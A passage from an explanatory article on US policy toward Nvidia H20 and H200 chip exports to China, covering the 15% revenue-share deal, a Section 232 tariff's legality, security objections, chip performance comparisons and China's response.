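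Trump based the tariff on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Secretary had found that the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and that this dependence endangers defence and critical infrastructure. The proclamation presents the tariff as a way to encourage domestic production, and exempts imports that help build up the American industry.

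Dong argued that this is still illegal. She reasoned that if the danger is that Americans depend on foreign chips, it makes little sense to exempt the chips Americans use and tax those passing through to China. The chips bound for China enter the United States only because the government requires it. She also argued that collecting the payment through customs instead of licensing does not take it outside ECRA's fee ban, and that the duty is in substance a tax on exports.

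The government has a better case for the tariff than for the 15% charge. It can cite a statute, a formal finding and a published rate, and judges are often reluctant to second-guess a president on national security. A court that looked only at where the importer pays might well uphold the tariff.

The Export Clause argument is stronger against the tariff than against the 15%, because the detour means that the chips leave from an American state. In the *IBM* case, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an older ruling that the clause covers duties on goods "by reason or because of their exportation or intended exportation". The tariff fits that description, since an importer owes it for sending a chip to China but not for keeping it in the country. The tariff also counts as an import duty only if TSMC makes the chips abroad. Heise pointed out that Nvidia could have H200s made entirely in the United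 States, where TSMC has a suitable factory in Arizona. Those chips would not be imported, so a 25% charge for sending them to China would be an export tax in name as well as in effect.

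## Security objections and the Chinese response

The legal dispute leaves open whether China should have been able to buy the chips at all. Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that a fee could not settle that question. Belanger's *Trump strikes “wild” deal making US firms pay 15% tax* (2025) quotes him as saying that if selling the H20 to China is a security risk, "we shouldn't be doing it to begin with". If it is not, he saw no reason for "this extra penalty on the sale".

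Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the CCP, said that the government should ban dangerous sales instead of making money from them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). He added that charging for them would signal to China and to America's allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee".

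These critics objected to companies paying to export, an arrangement commonly called "pay-to-play". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump’s chip deal sets new pay-to-play precedent for U.S. exporters* (2025) appeared three days after Trump's news conference. Krishnamoorthi and Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove used the phrase that November to announce a bill against fees for export licences, in Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Kamlager-Dove, Krishnamoorthi Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme* (2025). A ban on fees alone would still let BIS license the H20 without charge, which is consistent with Gertz's argument only if the chip is safe.

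The either/or argument is slightly too simple, because risk comes in degrees and a government may accept a small risk for a large enough benefit. A charge can also reduce the number of chips sold. To keep $10,000 from each chip after paying 15%, Nvidia would have to raise the price to about $11,765, and some buyers would drop out. But BIS could limit the number more reliably by writing a cap into the licences, and every chip that still reached China would be as capable as before. If Nvidia never paid the charge, as Teter testified, it did not have even this modest effect on the company's sales.

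Peter Harrell, a National Security Council official under President Biden, thought the fee would make the security problem worse. He told Export Compliance Daily that agencies would have a reason to issue harmful licences "because they want the cash". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the select committee, had a similar worry about the precedent. The incentive probably does not explain how BIS staff handled the first H20 licences. Some of the bureau's career employees, including lawyers, learned of the deal from the news, and one BIS official said that the licences did not state the payment as a condition. The political appointees and the White House would have had the incentive, and they could tell BIS what to approve.

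### The security case against the H20

In April 2025 the US government said it was restricting the H20 because the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A supercomputer divides one problem among thousands of chips that have to exchange data quickly, so it made sense to base the new requirement on memory and interconnect bandwidth. By August, Belanger reported, an official was suggesting, without giving a rationale, that H20 sales no longer compromised national security. The chip was the same as in April, although relations with Beijing had changed. Export Compliance Daily noted that the United States had rarely included security controls in trade talks before.

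Twenty former officials and policy specialists had already written to Lutnick on 28 July, asking him to restore the ban. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a policy group, published their letter. The signers included Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, and Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency. They called the H20 "a potent accelerator of China’s frontier AI capabilities, not an outdated AI chip". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had called the chip "heavily deprecated" earlier that month, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). The signers wrote two weeks before Trump announced the 15% fee, so their objections are to the sales themselves.

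The signers' main technical claim was that the H20 is better at inference (running a trained model) than the H100, a stronger Nvidia chip barred from China. They also expected the Chinese military to use the H20 and the models it runs. Under Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", the armed forces adapt commercial technology, and the signers cited a State Department assessment that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had supported military and intelligence work. The policy and the assessment are reasonable evidence that the military would benefit from chips sold to civilian buyers, but the signers offered no evidence of H20s in any particular weapon or command system.

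The buyers' identity became a bigger issue with the H200. In November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that BIS had approved exports to Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. All four Chinese firms the committee highlighted are on that list, according to Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026). Listing reflects the Pentagon's view of a company's military ties and does not show where a given chip is running.

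The letter also argued that making H20s could reduce the supply of chips for American companies. Tencent, ByteDance and Alibaba had reportedly ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, which need many of the same components and factories as the Blackwell chips American companies were waiting for. This is a good argument against making more H20s, but a much weaker one against selling those Nvidia already had in stock.

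Finally, the signers feared that other governments would conclude from the reversal that American controls were negotiable. They counted 24 other countries that needed licences for the H20 and might now ask for similar concessions. *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025), from the British research institute Chatham House, argued that the two chips were "unlikely to be gamechangers" for Chinese AI and that the greater danger was the use of licences as leverage over companies. That objection is compatible with Trump's view that the H20 was an unimpressive chip.

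### How good the H20 was

Trump called the H20 "obsolete". Its published specifications fit that description for arithmetic speed but not for memory. The comparison is with the H100 version for large servers, and the arithmetic figures are for the 16-bit numbers common in AI training.

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 148 | 989 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | 4.0 | 3.35 |
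| Memory capacity (gigabytes) | 96 | 80 |

The H20 does arithmetic at 15% of the H100's speed but can read its own memory 19% faster. Nvidia had to cut only the arithmetic speed to get under the earlier American limits. *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes chips designed to fit just inside the limits as an entirely predictable result of setting them.

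Training a model is usually limited by how fast the chips can do arithmetic, because they process many pieces of text together and use each number they fetch from memory in many calculations. Matching the arithmetic speed of one H100 takes almost seven H20s. A Chinese company could still train on H20s if it bought enough of them, but it would pay for far more chips, electricity and networking equipment.

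When running a trained model, however, the H20 can be faster than the H100. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read all the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, and do about two operations with each. If a model has 40 billion parameters of one byte each, reading those 40 gigabytes takes the H20 10 milliseconds and the H100 about 12. The arithmetic takes about half a millisecond on the H20 and less than a tenth of a millisecond on the H100, so both chips spend nearly all their time reading memory.

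The letter's claim probably comes from the Institute for Progress report *The H20 Problem*, which the signers cited. The report gives the H20 a 20% advantage over the H100 at inference, almost exactly its advantage in memory bandwidth. The letter is not independent confirmation of that figure, because Tim Fist co-wrote the report and signed the letter.

The H20's advantage also depends on how a company runs its models. If a chip generates answers for 100 users together, it can read the parameters once for all of them. That reading still takes about 10 milliseconds on the H20 and 12 on the H100, but the arithmetic now takes about 54 milliseconds on the H20 and 8 on the H100. The slower step determines the total time, so in this simplified case the H100 serves the group four and a half times as fast. Long answers narrow the H100's lead, because the chip must also keep a separate record of each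 user's text and reread it for every new token.

The signers were concerned about the long answers produced by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. A letter to Lutnick on the Senate Banking Committee website also linked these models to chips like the H20. Developers also have models generate many trial answers during training, so fast inference helps them build the next model as well as serve the current one. The H20 was a strong chip for this kind of work in 2025, so it was inaccurate to call it "obsolete".

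Moolenaar disputed Trump's other claim, that China already had an equivalent to the H20. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025) reports that he told Lutnick the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms mass-produced, especially in high-bandwidth memory. The $16 billion in orders suggests that Chinese buyers agreed with him, though some may have wanted Nvidia's software more than its hardware.

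### The case for selling

Fortune (2025) reported that Bessent and the White House insisted there were "no national security concerns" because the companies would sell China only less advanced chips. They were comparing the H20 with the best American chips, while critics were comparing it with what China could make or buy without it, which is the better test of how much a sale adds to Chinese capabilities. The sale could therefore pose a security risk even if Bessent was right that the H20 was several levels below the best chips.

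Huang argued that selling chips to China would keep its developers dependent on Nvidia, because those who write software for Nvidia's chips would find it hard to switch to Huawei's. If they could not buy Nvidia's chips, they would write for Huawei's, and Huawei might then sell the chips and software together to the rest of the world. Nvidia's spokesperson made a similar case in a statement to Export Compliance Daily on 11 August: "America cannot repeat 5G and lose telecommunication leadership." The statement compares chips to mobile networks, where Huawei became a leading supplier.

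This is in some tension with the claim that China already had a chip as good as the H20, because customers have less reason to remain dependent on a product they can replace at home, unless they are tied to its software. The 15% would also have worked against the aim of keeping customers dependent if Nvidia had added it to the price, since its chips would have become more expensive relative to Huawei's.

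In a letter to Lutnick on 25 August, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar agreed with Huang that direct sales could help keep Chinese firms reliant on American hardware. But he warned that chips even moderately better than China's own would help Chinese AI companies compete with American ones. He proposed a "rolling technical threshold", a performance limit that would change with the technology. Unlike a share of the revenue, such a limit would restrict the capability of the chips sold.

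### What Chinese officials did

The Chinese government had begun to question the H20 before the 15% deal became public. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Chinese officials cited American AI experts as saying that someone could shut the H20 down remotely or use it to track its users' locations, according to *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

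Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. The accusation seems to have rested on what experts reportedly said was possible, without a public examination of an actual H20, so it is weak evidence that the chip was unsafe. The concern was not far-fetched, though, because members of Congress had proposed that spring that exported AI chips include a way to check their location.

Asked about the deal on 11 August, the Chinese foreign ministry said that China had "made its position clear more than once" on American chip exports, Export Compliance Daily reported. The ministry neither accepted nor condemned the 15% payment. Its reply is not enough to show that Beijing rejected the H20 because Washington was taking a cut, particularly as the regulator had acted eleven days earlier.

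A less public measure affected sales most directly. In August, Chinese regulators issued guidance that steered state-backed organisations and infrastructure projects away from the H20, and customers widely cancelled contracts, according to Tom's Hardware. The site described this as informal pressure to buy domestic chips. It also reported that regulators later considered requiring companies to show that they were investing in Chinese accelerators, such as Huawei's, before importing the H200. This suggests that industrial policy was at least as important as fear of backdoors, and neither motive has much to do with the US government's 15% share.

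The newsletter asiabits reported that Beijing was pressing Washington in the trade talks to relax controls on high-bandwidth memory. The H20's main strength comes from this memory, which Chinese companies could also use in their own accelerators.

### State media and analysts

A WeChat channel linked to the state broadcaster CCTV went further than the foreign ministry, calling the H20 "unsafe" and warning that a hardware backdoor could allow a remote shutdown, according to asiabits. The warning repeated the regulator's concern and did not address the 15% payment. State media can indicate what officials want the public to hear, but the post was not a government decision and did not bind buyers.

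Beijing later treated the H200 more leniently than the H20. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reported outside analysts' view that the government wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" in Chinese AI while still aiming for self-sufficiency. Beijing has not announced such a policy, but the explanation fits the hardware. Tom's Hardware rated the H200 as roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and most of that difference is in the arithmetic that training needs. A government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers could sensibly discourage the H20 and let in a few H200s.

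### What happened to sales

Chinese discouragement was probably the main reason Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 fell so far short of what the company had thought possible. Nvidia had licences by then, and its largest Chinese customers had reportedly placed huge orders for the chip earlier in the year. Trump did not clear the better H200 until December, so it cannot explain the shortfall unless buyers were already holding out for something better.

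Other causes may have contributed. The licences covered only certain products and customers, and months of reversals in Washington gave buyers a reason to look elsewhere. AMD sold far more MI308s in China in the last quarter of the year, which shows that Beijing had not closed the market to every American accelerator. The regulator's questions and the reported guidance were about Nvidia's H20.

Both governments then kept H200 deliveries small in 2026. BIS reviewed applications case by case and approved about 879,000 of the 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, but the news site EconoTimes (2026) noted that the licensing records are marked "Approved, not shipped". In July, Kessler called the shipments so far "trivial", according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about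 10,000 of the 100,000 H200s that Washington would let each of them buy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Reuters, 2026). The same report said Beijing wanted the two companies to keep the hardware outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers.
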